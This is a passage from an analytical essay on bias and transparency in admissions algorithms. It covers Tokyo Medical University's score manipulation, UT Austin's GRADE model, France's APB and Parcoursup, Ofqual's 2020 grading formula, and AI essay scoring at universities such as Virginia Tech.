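An interim report on 23 October did not name the schools under suspicion. The education minister asked universities to come forward, according to Times Higher Education's *More Japanese universities face admissions discrimination claims*. That article repeated a Japanese newspaper's report that the schools included Juntendo and Showa. Showa, another Tokyo university, had admitted raising the scores of younger applicants.

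The ministry's final report came on 14 December. Rappler counted improper practices at ten of the 81 schools, four of which had discriminated against women. *私立大学の入学者選抜とその公正*, a law journal note by 清野, counts nine schools and questions the ministry's authority to make such findings. It argues that the ministry never made clear whether it was giving guidance or taking a formal decision, which made its findings hard for a university to challenge legally.

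Some of the rejected applicants later received places. Universities that admitted them at first took those places out of the 2019 intake, which would have left fewer for that year's applicants. MEXT's *医学部医学科の募集人員減への臨時的な措置について* (2018) let these universities exceed their normal intake in 2019, provided that they made up for it with smaller intakes over the following years, up to a maximum of five. This spread the loss of places over later applicants, who were not responsible for the earlier wrongdoing either.

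Later pass rates make it hard to tell how much the exposure changed admissions. At ten national universities between Hokkaido and Tokyo, men's combined pass rate was 1.03 times women's in 2017, 1.25 times in 2018, and 1.10 times in the figures posted by MEXT (2025). Because the ratio moved so much in one year, anyone would need a longer series to attribute a change to reform. These ten schools also provide little evidence about the private universities where suspicion had been strongest.

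The ministry also revised its admissions rules after an expert panel reported in May 2019. Five years later, MEXT (2024) announced that a university had, without good reason, awarded points by age in its admissions for foreign students. The university had also scored applicants on how much money they had, when it should only have checked that they could support themselves.

### An auditor shown only the official procedure

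JUAA reviewed Tokyo Medical twice while the rule was in force, in 2010 and 2017. After the second review, it certified that the university met its standards, and the certification was valid until March 2025 (*東京医科大学に対する大学評価（認証評価）結果*, 2018). The university had told the reviewers that its selection committee chose the successful applicants and two further bodies approved the list. It also wrote in its self-assessment that its everyday auditing worked effectively.

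Much of that description may have been accurate. Presumably the meetings took place and the attendees discussed the scores they were given. But an auditor could have attended every meeting and read every document prepared for it without learning that someone had changed the scores beforehand.

To find the alteration, the auditor had to compare the examiners' marks on the essays with the marks that reached the committee. The 2018 formula would have turned a 70 into a 76 for most men and a 56 for women. On a graph of the committee's marks against the examiners', all the women would lie on one straight line and most of the men on a parallel line 20 points above it. A few dozen essays would have been plenty, and the auditor would not have needed to read the program.

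This check suits a rule imposed on top of human judgement, but it would not work on a program built to copy past decisions, like the one at St George's, where the bias probably came from the human judgements themselves. It would also miss any prejudice in how Tokyo Medical's examiners marked the essays. An auditor could look for that by having the essays marked again with the applicants' names and sex removed.

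A flip test would have exposed the formula at once, but only if auditors ran it on the program the university actually used. The university had hidden its rule from reviewers, and it could have given auditors a different program.

JUAA withdrew Tokyo Medical University's certification in January 2019, partly because the university's self-assessment contained false statements. The university promised to control exam data more tightly and to have a new committee of outsiders audit its admissions. JUAA (2021) judged that the reforms were real and certified the university again.

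In its questionnaire, the ministry asked universities that denied any irregularity whether they still had lists of each applicant's results and the papers from their selection meetings. At Tokyo Medical, the meeting papers would have contained the altered scores, so keeping them would not have been enough to reveal the changes.

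## An openly published admissions model at the University of Texas, 2013 to 2020

In 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began using software called GRADE (Graduate Admissions Evaluator) to score applicants to its PhD program. Its two developers, graduate student Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen, a professor in the department, published a description of it the same year. Tokyo Medical University, by contrast, hid its scoring rule from applicants and reviewers. GRADE drew wide criticism only at the end of 2020, when the department announced that it had already stopped using it. No published audit has shown whether GRADE discriminated.

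### From past decisions to a score

In the early 1990s the department received about 200 PhD applications a year, and by 2013 almost three times as many. At least two professors read every file, usually for 10 to 30 minutes each, and scored it from 0 to 5. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) estimated in *GRADE* that continuing this way would take about 700 hours of faculty time a year.

GRADE's developers trained it to predict whether the admissions committee would admit an applicant. The training data were 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, each marked as admitted or rejected. That total looks too small. The department considered 545 applications in 2011 and received 562 in 2012, which leaves only 360 for 2009 and 2010 combined. Some applications were probably missing from the data, and an auditor would want to know which ones.

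GRADE used each applicant's grades, scores on the GRE (a standard test for American graduate schools), research area, preferred supervisor, residency status and highest degree. It also used letters of recommendation, after reducing each applicant's letters to 50 numbers that summarised the words in them. The developers left out the statement of purpose because it did not improve the predictions. They also left out publications and awards, which they could not reliably extract.

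An applicant's earlier university counted in two ways. The developers surveyed the department's professors and sorted universities into "elite", "good" and "other". GRADE also looked at how past applicants from the same university had fared. In simplified form, it estimated

admission rate = (α + number admitted) / (α + β + number of applicants)

The constants α and β pull the estimate towards a typical rate when a university has sent few applicants. If α is 1 and β is 9, a university with eight successes among 20 applicants gets an estimate of 30%, one with no successes among 20 gets about 3%, and one that has never sent an applicant gets 10%. Three new applicants with identical records, one from each university, would therefore start with very different estimates. The data contained 714 universities, so many of these estimates must have depended on one or two earlier decisions.

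GRADE then combined everything in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum like the one at St George's into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

An automatic procedure, rather than a person as at St George's, chose the weights that minimised

prediction error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The second part adds a penalty for every nonzero weight, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An item has a weight of zero unless it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty. Of the 427 numbers that described each applicant, only 58 received a nonzero weight.

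Finally, GRADE ranked each applicant's probability against those of all past and present applicants and converted the rank into a score. An applicant at the 49.5th percentile scored 3.5, for example, and one at the 96.8th scored 4.5. The developers chose these conversions to match how professors had scored past applicants.

### Who got a full reading

The score determined how much attention an application received. The table gives the figures for 2013.

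| GRADE score | Applications | Share | First reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 | 27 | 5% | Quick check |
| Above 3.83 and up to 4.4 | 148 | 25% | Full review |
| 3.83 or below | 413 | 70% | Quick check |

A full review took about 20 minutes on average, and a check took about four. During a check, the reviewer looked for things GRADE could not take into account, such as publications or a well-known letter writer. Reviewers who disagreed with GRADE's score had to do a full review and enter their own score. The committee gave 103 applications a second round of review and made the final decisions at a meeting.

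GRADE therefore rejected nobody by itself, but an applicant with a low score might get four minutes of one professor's time. This could have hurt applicants who followed the department's advice. In an FAQ, UT Austin (2016) told applicants that there was no minimum GRE score, and that they should use the statement of purpose to explain any scores they thought were misleading. In the 2013 model, a quantitative GRE score below the 80th percentile made admission very unlikely, and GRADE did not use the statement as an input. The developers also did not list the statement among the things to look for during a check. If the department still used GRADE in much the same way in 2016, an applicant's explanation could easily have gone unread.

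### How well it copied the committee

GRADE predicted 87.1% of the committee's decisions correctly in 2013. The committee admitted only 92 of 588 applicants, so a program that rejected everybody would have scored 84.4%. The difference is about 16 applicants, and Waters and Miikkulainen acknowledged that the accuracy figure meant little by itself. GRADE was more useful for finding clear rejections. It could identify about half of the applicants the committee rejected while including almost none of those the committee admitted.

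But the committee had seen GRADE's scores before it decided, so the scores may have caused some of the agreement. The developers had a cleaner test from 2012, when they ran GRADE alongside the normal process without showing reviewers its output, but the accuracy figures they published are from 2013.

The published evaluation of GRADE includes a comparison that is missing from accounts of the agreement check at St George's. GRADE matched a professor's scores somewhat less well than another professor would have. It came within 0.2 points of a human reviewer on 40% of files, while two human reviewers came that close to each other on 50.3%. As at St George's, these figures measure only agreement with the selectors, and nobody could observe how the rejected applicants would have done.

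The time savings were large. In 2011 the committee did 1,125 full reviews for 545 applicants. In 2013, by the developers' count, it needed 362 for 588 applicants, about 70% fewer per applicant. The developers estimated that total reviewing time fell by 74%, from 549 hours to 145, and called this conservative. However, they left out 150 reviews by committee members who had ignored the chair's instructions. At 20 minutes each, those reviews would add 50 hours and reduce the saving to 64%.

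The same 150 reviews are slight evidence in GRADE's favour. According to the developers, they made no difference to the outcome, which suggests that more reading might not have changed many decisions. But the reviewers could see GRADE's scores, which may have influenced how they read the files.

### What "zero weight" means

GRADE did not normally use gender or ethnicity as inputs. In an experiment, Waters and Miikkulainen added gender, ethnicity and national origin, and the procedure gave all three a weight of zero. They took this as a sign that the department admitted people on academic merit. Miikkulainen repeated the argument in *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (The Register, 2020), saying that reviewers had not used these characteristics in their decisions.

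The experiment makes a large, direct penalty for being a woman less likely, but it cannot support that conclusion. For a yes-or-no item such as "is a woman", the procedure leaves the weight at zero whenever

|women admitted − women expected to be admitted| ≤ λ

The expected number is what the model predicts from all the other items. Suppose the model predicts that the committee will admit 40 women over four years, and the committee admits 36. If λ is 5, the weight is zero, although women received 10% fewer places than expected. The developers reported neither λ nor the expected and actual numbers, so readers can't tell how big a gap the experiment would have missed.

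Graduate school grades also received zero weight, though professors choosing PhD students very likely considered them. Other items probably provided most of the same information, or too few applicants had such grades for them to improve the predictions. Sex could likewise have influenced the professors' decisions and still received zero weight.

Proxies are a more serious problem. If the committee had tended to reject applicants from women's colleges, GRADE would have predicted fewer admissions from those colleges. The expected number of women admitted would then have fallen along with the actual number, leaving no gap for the item "is a woman" to explain. The procedure would have given sex a weight of zero even though the model still gave women lower scores because of their colleges. Residency status could have acted as a proxy for national origin in the same way, and the developers did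 not report its weight.

Letters of recommendation could also act as a proxy for sex. Words such as "best", "award" and "research" predicted admission, while "good", "class" and "programming" predicted rejection. If professors write about men's research and women's coursework, GRADE would have scored women lower without being given anyone's sex. Nobody has reported whether the letters in Austin differed in this way. Newer systems use far more of an application's text. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) found that a model with no gender field could tell a man's application from a woman's 99.6% of the time when given one of each.

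GRADE had no entry for sex, so an auditor could not have run a flip test on sex and would have had to change a proxy, such as the applicant's college or the wording of a letter. GRADE already contained a routine that could do this. The routine replaced each item in turn with other applicants' values and measured how much the predicted chance of admission changed, in order to show reviewers an applicant's strengths and weaknesses. The developers could have used it to replace a women's college with a comparable coeducational one.

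The developers could also have made much simpler comparisons. The zero-weight experiment required records of applicants' gender and ethnicity, so they could have compared each group's scores, admission rates and share of applicants who got only a quick check. The 2012 trial allowed a better comparison because it produced a GRADE score and an independent human score for the same applicants. As at St George's, comparing the two scores by sex could have revealed bias that the program had added, but not bias it had copied from human reviewers. The developers published none of these comparisons.

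### The critics' case

Yasmeen Musthafa, a PhD student in plasma physics at the University of California, Irvine, drew attention to GRADE on Twitter in November 2020. Musthafa told Inside Higher Ed that letters and personal statements let applicants with weaker grades make their case, and that GRADE threw this out completely. This criticism is fair for the personal statements but too strong for the letters, which GRADE did use, though only as patterns of words.

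Critics also argued that GRADE might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities. This is plausible because a university's past results and its reputation among the department's professors both affected the score. The developers did not publish ratings for individual universities, so it is unclear whether this happened.

The GRE was a similar concern. Don Fussell, who chaired the department, told The Daily Texan (2020) that it was well understood that the test had biases and that universities had probably relied on it too much. According to the university, the department had dropped GRADE a few months earlier. Fussell's remark shows that he had doubts about one of the model's most important inputs, but not that GRADE treated anyone unfairly.

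Steve Rolston, chair of physics at the University of Maryland, objected that GRADE had built in whatever bias the committee had in 2013. He also doubted that a human check was much of a safeguard, because a reviewer who has seen a low score will read the file differently. Reviewers did sometimes overrule GRADE. In the developers' results, the largest disagreements were over applicants whom GRADE scored between 1 and 2 and reviewers scored between 2 and 4. But those are only the cases where a reviewer noticed a problem. To find out how often the score discouraged reviewers from looking harder, the department would have had to hide it from some of them and compare their decisions with those of the rest.

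Manish Raghavan, who was studying algorithmic bias at Cornell University, was surprised that nobody seemed to have checked how scores differed between demographic groups. This was the strongest criticism because he didn't have to guess what the results of a check would be.

### How it ended

Musthafa posted the criticism on 30 November 2020, the day before Waters and Miikkulainen were due to speak about GRADE to Maryland's physics department. During the talk, their own department replied on Twitter that it had phased GRADE out and was "aware of the potential to encode bias into ML-based systems like GRADE".

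The university soon gave another reason for stopping, saying in a statement to The Register that changes in data and software had made GRADE increasingly difficult to maintain. It also said the department had used GRADE from the 2013 to the 2019 academic years and stopped in early 2020. Texas Standard had implied that the department stopped in December, and corrected its story after hearing from the university.

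Several later accounts credit the critics with ending GRADE. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) says that critics successfully argued for its discontinuation, and Horizons' *No more AI for application assessments* says the decision followed Musthafa's criticism. Both accounts are wrong if the university's date is right. That date comes only from the university, which gave it after the criticism began. However, within about a day of Musthafa's posts, the department described GRADE as already phased out, which fits an earlier decision better than a sudden one.

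The two reasons are compatible, because a department worried about bias would have had less reason to repair ageing software. The department acknowledged that GRADE could be biased but did not report finding any bias.

### What is alleged and what is established

The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI systems, has retitled its entry on GRADE, *Incident 135*. The original title said that GRADE "allegedly reinforced historical inequalities". The 2026 title, shown on the database's *Austin Waters* page, says that GRADE "reportedly reduced review" of lower-scored applicants amid concerns about bias. The new title is more accurate because the developers themselves documented the reduction in review, and the entry relies on two news reports, neither of which contains an audit.

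The claims that the reduction fell more heavily on women or ethnic minorities, or that anyone lost a place because of it, remain allegations. Inside Higher Ed reported that nearly 80% of the university's computer science undergraduates in 2017 were men, but that figure is not evidence of GRADE's effects because GRADE scored only graduate applicants.

The time to discovery can't be calculated because there is no evidence of bias. The seven years between publication and wide criticism measure how long outsiders took to start questioning the model.

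### What publication could and could not do

Publication gave outsiders much more information than they had at St George's or Tokyo Medical. Critics could object to the "elite" category, the treatment of letters and the four-minute checks without relying on a leak or a chance observation, because the developers had described all three.

But the published description did not reach the people most likely to object. It appeared in the proceedings of an AI conference and then, in March 2014, in an open-access article in *AI Magazine*, also by Waters and Miikkulainen (2014). Readers of both would mostly have been interested in the technique. In July 2020, *As Colleges Move Away From the SAT, Will Admissions Algorithms Step In?* (Koenig, 2020) surveyed admissions algorithms and worries about bias in them without mentioning GRADE. Applicants had the most at stake, but they may never have known that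 a program was scoring them. The university declined to answer when The Register asked whether it had told them.

A reader who found the paper in 2013 could not have determined from it how GRADE affected women. At St George's, reading the rule would have been enough to find the bias, but GRADE's effect depended on which universities the women came from, what their letters said and how the model weighted both. To measure it, an outsider needed either the working model or records of individual applicants, and the developers published neither.

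UT Austin (2020) announced that its graduate programs had received more applications from Asian American, Black and Hispanic students and had admitted more of them. But totals for the whole university give no information about one department's scoring program. Records of individual applicants would have been far more useful. In *Can AI Transform Graduate Computer Science Admissions?*, Prakash and Seyam (2025) used 9,315 such records from a computer science department to look for patterns by sex, race and nationality that a model might learn.

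Even with those records, one year of data would have been too little to detect a moderate disadvantage. Suppose a fifth of the 588 applicants in 2013 were women. With about 16% of applicants admitted, the rates for men and women would have had to differ by roughly seven percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Seven years of similar data would have been enough to detect a gap of about three points. Someone at the university would have had to collect and compare the figures every year, and no account of GRADE mentions anyone with that job.

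## Disputes over access to national algorithms in France and England, 2016 to 2020

The national admissions and grading systems in France and England affected hundreds of thousands of school-leavers at once, while GRADE scored a few hundred applicants a year for one department. In both countries, people argued over who should be able to see how the systems worked. French students spent years trying to find out how universities ranked applicants, and won only partial access to that information in 2020. England's exam regulator published its grade-estimation formula on the day the results came out, and the government abandoned it four days later.

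### France's first platform and its lottery

French school-leavers used to apply through a single website, Admission Post-Bac (APB). It dated from 2003 and went national in 2009, according to AFP's *Etudes supérieures* (2017). By 2017 it handled about 850,000 candidates, according to *Admission Post-Bac* (2017) by Etalab, the state data office. Selective courses chose their own students, but ordinary university courses had no right to select, so APB ranked their applicants when too many people applied.

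APB's ranking algorithm used three criteria, in descending order of importance: the candidate's home education district, how high the candidate had placed the course on a list of preferences, and the candidate's family situation. If candidates were still tied, APB gave each a random number. A second algorithm then made the offers. Universities could not change the ranking.

The lottery caused great resentment, but it was the part of the system least open to bias, because tied applicants all had the same chance. The first criterion was more likely to produce unequal chances, since it favoured applicants who lived near a popular university.

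France's data protection authority, CNIL, received a complaint about APB on 25 November 2016 and inspected the system the following March. Its *Décision n° MED-2017-053 du 30 août 2017* (2017) gave the higher education ministry three months to comply with the law. French law prohibited decisions with legal effects based solely on automated profiling, but no human had any say in who got into the non-selective courses. When candidates challenged a refusal, the ministry replied that the course was full and that the law set three criteria, without mentioning an algorithm.

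CNIL did not find that APB had discriminated against any group. It had given an opinion on the draft rules for APB in March 2011, almost six and a half years earlier, but as at St George's, an official review before adoption had not prevented the problem.

Publishing the code was difficult for other reasons. According to the law firm Alain Bensoussan (2018), Etalab explained that APB was an inherited system not designed to be open, and that its personal data needed anonymising before publication. The government replaced APB soon afterwards.

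### Fifteen thousand local formulas

The new platform, Parcoursup, handled admissions from 2018. Candidates choose up to ten courses without ranking them, and a commission for each course ranks the applicants, mainly on their school records. The ministry offers commissions a spreadsheet in which they can set weights for marks and other items. The Cour des comptes, the state auditor, reported in *Un premier bilan de l'accès à l'enseignement supérieur* (2020) that a third of courses, covering two-thirds of candidates, used the spreadsheet in 2019. Other commissions used their own tools or ranked applicants by hand.

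The auditors counted about 15,000 of these "local algorithms". The ministry had published the core of Parcoursup's central code on 21 May 2018, the day before the first offers, but that code could not show how a commission had ranked applicants. The auditors calculated that 99% of the platform's source code remained closed.

A 2016 law required French public bodies to publish the main algorithms they used for decisions about individuals. The 2018 law behind Parcoursup exempted the commissions to protect the secrecy of their deliberations. Only rejected candidates could ask how a commission had assessed an application, and they could ask only about their own, after the decision.

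UNEF, a national students' union, asked universities for the formulas anyway. In February 2019 a court in Guadeloupe ruled in its favour, but in June the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned the ruling because the exemption was clear. UNEF had also asked the University of La Réunion for its formulas and source code. The university did not reply, and under French law its silence counted as a refusal from 22 November 2018 (Conseil d'État, 2020). That dispute led to a challenge to the exemption itself.

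In *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020*, the Conseil constitutionnel, which decides whether laws comply with the constitution, upheld the exemption on one condition. Once the national admissions round is over, each institution must publish the criteria it used and state to what extent it used algorithms.

Both sides claimed victory the same day. UNEF's *Parcoursup* (2020) welcomed the end of secrecy and described the decision as an order to publish the algorithms, while the ministry announced in MESRI's *Parcoursup* (2020) that the court had confirmed the system. The ministry's reading was closer to the text, because the condition does not require universities to publish source code or weights. A list of criteria can show that a course considers an applicant's school, but not whether the school counts for more than the marks. UNEF still gained something, because outsiders previously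 had no right to learn which criteria a commission had actually applied.

The Conseil constitutionnel accepted the exemption partly because the law required a commission to assess the merits of each application, so an algorithm could not decide alone. But two months earlier, the auditors had reported that courses with thousands of applicants had a few weeks at most to rank them, and that human intervention had become marginal. Commission members might discuss the weights at the start and then read only a few unusual files themselves. The court relied on how commissions were supposed to work, and CNIL had admitted that it could not check them all.

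There was also evidence that publication did little harm. Sports science departments across France had agreed on a common set of weights in 2018 and put it online. The auditors found that this had attracted hardly any comment.

### What officials found about applicants' schools

UNEF and a school pupils' union were among those who complained to France's rights ombudsman, as was the president of the council of Seine-Saint-Denis, a poor area on the edge of Paris. They feared that universities were favouring applicants from prestigious schools. The ombudsman asked eight Paris institutions how they chose their students, but only four replied, according to Défenseur des droits (2019).

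One Paris university admitted that some of its commissions had programmed a fixed advantage for applicants from schools in the city. The commissions wrongly thought they had to enforce the limit on applicants from outside the area. The head of the education district applied that limit separately, so applicants from the suburbs could have been disadvantaged twice.

The ministry said that one university took account of the applicant's school for a fairer reason, so that applicants from certain Paris schools would not suffer for their teachers' strict marking. The problem is real, but the auditors' data suggest that a school's reputation is a poor guide to how strictly it marks. The auditors compared each school's own marks with its results in the baccalauréat, the national school-leaving exam. Of two Paris schools with excellent exam results, one marked 1.2 points lower than the average school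 and the other slightly higher. Among schools where nobody got top honours, some marked up to 1.8 points too generously and others a point too harshly.

French schools mark out of 20, so differences of this size matter. Suppose two applicants both have 14, one from a school that marks 1.2 points too low and the other from a school that marks 1.8 points too high. Correcting for the schools gives

14 + 1.2 = 15.2 and 14 − 1.8 = 12.2

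The auditors proposed hiding the school's name from commissions and giving them a measure of its marking instead. This would be fairer than relying on reputation, though it would still treat every pupil at a school as if the same teacher had marked them.

To find out how common the practice was, the auditors obtained complete data on the admissions rounds and trained machine-learning models to infer which criteria each course had used. This did not require the universities' formulas. They found that in 2019, up to 20% of commissions for the most oversubscribed non-selective courses took the applicant's school into account. The ministry denied that this was an established practice. Such models can fail to separate a school's influence from that of something else its pupils share, so the 20% figure is less certain than what the universities themselves acknowledged. The auditors were the only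 outside body with the complete data, so independent researchers could not check the figure.

### How Ofqual calculated a grade

In March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic. Students still needed A-level grades to take up their university places. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have got and to rank the students in each subject.

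The teachers' generous estimates would have put 65% of A-level grades at B or above, compared with 51.1% in 2019. Ofqual also worried that some schools had been more generous than others. It had already announced that a school's past results would count for more than its teachers' grades, and that the model would not adjust for any upward trend in those results.

For each subject at each school, the formula predicted the share of students who should get a particular grade or better:

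P = c + r(q − p)

Here *c* is the share of the school's recent students who achieved that grade. The formula then uses GCSE results to adjust for differences between this year's students and earlier ones. *q* is the share of this year's students who would be predicted to achieve the grade, based on their GCSE results and national patterns, and *p* is the equivalent share for earlier students. The value of *r* depends on how many students have GCSE records. The table follows an example from Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), in which a school has 35 students and *r* is 0.89.

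| | A* | B or above | C or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past results (*c*) | 6.7% | 42.7% | 74.2% |
| Predicted for this year's students (*q*) | 6.5% | 43.7% | 68.1% |
| Predicted for earlier students (*p*) | 5.2% | 38.3% | 62.6% |
| Final prediction (*P*) | 7.9% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
| Number of students out of 35 | 3 | 17 | 28 |

The school's ranking then determined who got which grade. The student ranked 17th got a B and the one ranked 18th got a C, even if their teachers had given both a B. The student ranked last got a U (a fail) because about 3% of students were due to fail. Finally, exam boards adjusted the grade boundaries to bring national results close to a target, which could move students near a boundary up or down.

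An outstanding student at a school with weak past results was at particular risk. If nobody there had recently achieved an A* and that year's students had similar GCSE results to earlier ones, the predicted share of A* grades was zero. The school's best student could then get an A* only if the national adjustment moved the grade boundary, however good the student's own record was.

Ofqual tested the formula on 2019 data. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of its predictions were within one grade of the real result. But a student can lose a university place over a single grade. Ofqual also assumed that teachers had ranked their students correctly, so the test could not measure mistakes or prejudice in the rankings.

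### Why small classes did better

Past results are a poor guide for a class of three or four, so Ofqual relied more on teachers' grades when numbers were small. It measured size by combining this year's students with those in the past data:

H = 1 / (0.5/students this year + 0.5/past students)

This is the harmonic mean, an average that stays closer to the smaller number. If H was above 15, the formula ignored the teachers' grades and used only their ranking. Below a lower limit, it used the teachers' grades alone. In between, it mixed the two, and the weight on the teachers' grades was

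(15 − H) / (15 − lower limit)

The table uses a lower limit of 5, one of the values Ofqual tested. It assumes that at each of three schools, teachers gave half their students an A or better, while the statistical prediction was 20%.

| Students this year | Past students | H | Weight on teachers' grades | Share getting A or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 100% | 50% |
| 6 | 18 | 9 | 60% | 38% |
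| 30 | 90 | 45 | 0% | 20% |

In the class of four, both students whose teachers expected an A would get one, compared with only six of the 15 in the class of 30. If the teachers were equally generous at all three schools, the students in the smallest class gained the most from that generosity.

In the 2019 data, the rule would have applied to the 18.5% of A-level entries that came from schools where H was 15 or less for that subject. Ofqual had expected the rule to raise grades. It considered lowering grades in larger classes to keep national results steady, but decided that this would be unfair to the students in those classes. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points from 2019.

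The rule did not refer to school type, but it helped schools that taught many small classes. Private schools often do, whereas sixth-form colleges tend to teach popular subjects to large groups. Private schools were therefore likely to gain more, even if their teachers graded no more generously than others.

### Warnings before results day

The Royal Statistical Society wrote to Ofqual in April 2020 to warn of some of the difficulties and offer help, according to Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row*. The Society thought Ofqual's technical advisory group had too few members from outside government and the exam regulators, and suggested two of its Fellows. Ofqual would consider them only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. The Society's president and a vice-president, Ashby and Witherspoon (2020), later wrote that the terms had given them "real concern".

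The Royal Statistical Society accepted that advisers should not comment publicly on the group's work while it was under way, but objected that the confidentiality agreement would stop its Fellows from discussing the model Ofqual eventually chose. Ofqual's chair, Taylor (2020), replied that the Society had misread the agreement and had received assurances about it on 3 July. According to Research Live's *Ofqual hits back at RSS A-level criticisms*, he said it barred members only from disclosing confidential information shared within the group. The Society's chief executive called Ofqual's defence "desperate", and the headline of Civil Service World's *A-Level row* gives the Society's view that the terms would have gagged experts for five years.

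Even on Taylor's reading, the agreement could have prevented useful criticism. An adviser who had found a flaw in a confidential document could have told the public that the model was bad, but could not have explained why until Ofqual published the details. But the Society's refusal also meant that Ofqual lost the advice of two independent statisticians while it could still have changed the model.

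A minister later defended Ofqual in the House of Lords by noting that a member of the Society had sat on the advisory group. That does not answer the complaint that too few of the group's members were independent. In the same exchange, recorded in Hansard's *Education* (2020), another peer said that Cambridge Assessment, which runs one of the exam boards, had warned Ofqual and the government of serious flaws two weeks before results day.

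The Royal Statistical Society went public a week before the results. Its *RSS EPAG statement on grade adjustment in 2020 examinations in the UK* (2020) stressed that the Society had been raising the same issues since Ofqual's first consultations.

Critics still did not have the full formula. Britain's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2020), supported withholding it until results day because teachers might have changed their grades if they had known how the model worked, and outsiders might have tried to rebuild it and published confusing estimates. The first reason was a good one only until schools submitted their grades in June. Publishing the formula then would have given statisticians about two months to look for problems, which would have outweighed the harm from some confusing estimates.

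### Four days in August

Students received their A-level results on 13 August 2020, the day Ofqual published its technical report. The Society asked the statistics watchdog for a review the next day, and students protested outside the Department for Education. On 17 August the authorities decided to award teachers' grades instead, according to a notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that students kept their calculated grade if it was higher.

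Ofqual had reported that 96.4% of calculated grades were the same as the teacher's grade or within one grade of it. With about 733,000 A-level entries, as in 2019, the other 3.6% would be more than 26,000 grades that differed from the teacher's by two or more.

The review went ahead after the formula was withdrawn. In December, the head of a new expert group on sharing exam data wrote in a blog post for Ofqual (2020) that rebuilding trust in the system was urgent. The group's task was to widen researchers' access to data on schools and students' performance.

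### Protected characteristics, school and region

Most of the problems in both countries concerned an applicant's school or region. Neither is a protected characteristic under Britain's Equality Act 2010, but French law prohibits discrimination in education by place of residence. Most French pupils attend a state school assigned by address, so the school can be a proxy for where they live. The French ombudsman concluded that favouring or rejecting applicants because of their school's location could be discrimination.

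Figures on applicants from Créteil, the education district east of Paris, show how hard it is to measure a regional disadvantage. The number who received at least one offer in Paris rose by 64.8% when Parcoursup replaced APB, but the number who accepted one fell by 0.4%. The ombudsman suspected that obstacles remained. But APB made each candidate one offer at a time, whereas Parcoursup can make several at once, which means the number receiving a Paris offer could rise sharply without universities becoming more open to these applicants.

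The evidence on sex and ethnic origin is thinner. The French auditors wrote that nothing had really established discrimination by sex or name in the 2018 round, though they didn't report a test that had ruled it out. The ministry made most applications anonymous in 2019 anyway, but commissions could still use the applicant's school.

Ofqual compared results across demographic and socio-economic groups and found no evidence that its process had introduced bias. This is a limited claim, like the BMJ editorial's view that the St George's program had added no new bias. Ofqual designed its formula to reproduce each school's past results. If an ethnic group had done worse in earlier exams because its members attended weaker schools, the formula would have preserved that gap. Group averages also could not show what happened to an exceptional student at one of those schools.

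### Why England moved faster

On results day, every English school could compare the grades its teachers had submitted with the formula's grades and see whose had fallen, much as Collier could compare two scores for the same applicant. A lower grade didn't prove that the formula was wrong, because teachers had been generous. But Ofqual explained in its report how it had calculated the grades, so people could argue about the method as well as the results.

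Rejected French applicants had no second decision to compare with their rejection. Each local formula affected only the people who applied to that course, and only applicants who had already been rejected could ask about it. The constitutional ruling came more than 16 months after the University of La Réunion refused UNEF's request by not replying, and it still did not give UNEF the source code it had asked for.

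Neither publishing a method nor affecting large numbers of people would have been enough alone to bring quick scrutiny. GRADE's method was public for seven years before it drew wide criticism. APB affected about 850,000 people in a year, but CNIL did not issue its formal notice until eight years after the platform went national. In England, a very large number of people could see a result and an explanation of it on the same day.

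The government also had a replacement ready, because exam boards already held the teachers' grades. France had to build a new platform and pass a new law to replace APB. England dropped its formula within four days in August partly because it was easy to abandon, and partly because people quickly saw its effects. Ofqual had about four months' warning, counting from the Society's first letter in April, but students had not yet received the grades that provided the most persuasive evidence.

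## Testing present-day admissions models for bias

The French and English systems worked mainly from school marks, rankings and exam results. American universities now also use AI on essays, letters and interviews. Some of these tools use a language model, a kind of AI that reads and writes text, which can score an essay without anyone choosing a weight for sex or birthplace. An auditor therefore has no such weight to look up and has to test how the tool behaves.

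### Where universities use AI

Universities stress that people still make the admissions decisions, according to the Associated Press report *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025). *AI will now read your medical school application*, an article by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), describes two medical schools in New York where AI does the first screening. The table combines the two accounts.

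| University | What the AI does | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech | Scores application essays | Scores alongside a person |
| University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill | Supplies data on essays and transcripts | Informs the people who evaluate each application |
| Caltech | Interviews applicants on video about their research projects | Checks authenticity, and faculty review the interviews |
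| Georgia Tech | Reads transfer students' transcripts | Records courses |
| Stony Brook | Reviews transcripts and, in trials, summarises essays and letters | Summarises for admissions officers |
| Zucker and NYU Grossman medical schools | Sorts applications before the committee reads them | Screens |

Virginia Tech began using a model to score application essays in the 2025–26 admissions round. Two people used to score each of an applicant's four short essays. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) explain that one person and one model now score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a second person reads it if their scores differ by more than two points. The university trained the model on past essays and its scoring rubric. It says its researchers tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but gives no results.

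The two-point rule protects applicants from an erratic model better than from a biased one. A model that took one and a half points off every essay by a foreign applicant would rarely trigger a second reading. That may not matter much if the model's score is only used to confirm the human reader's, as the university says. But if the model has learned a prejudice that the reader shares, their scores will be close and nobody else will read the essay. Under the old system, a second person always read it and might not have shared the prejudice.

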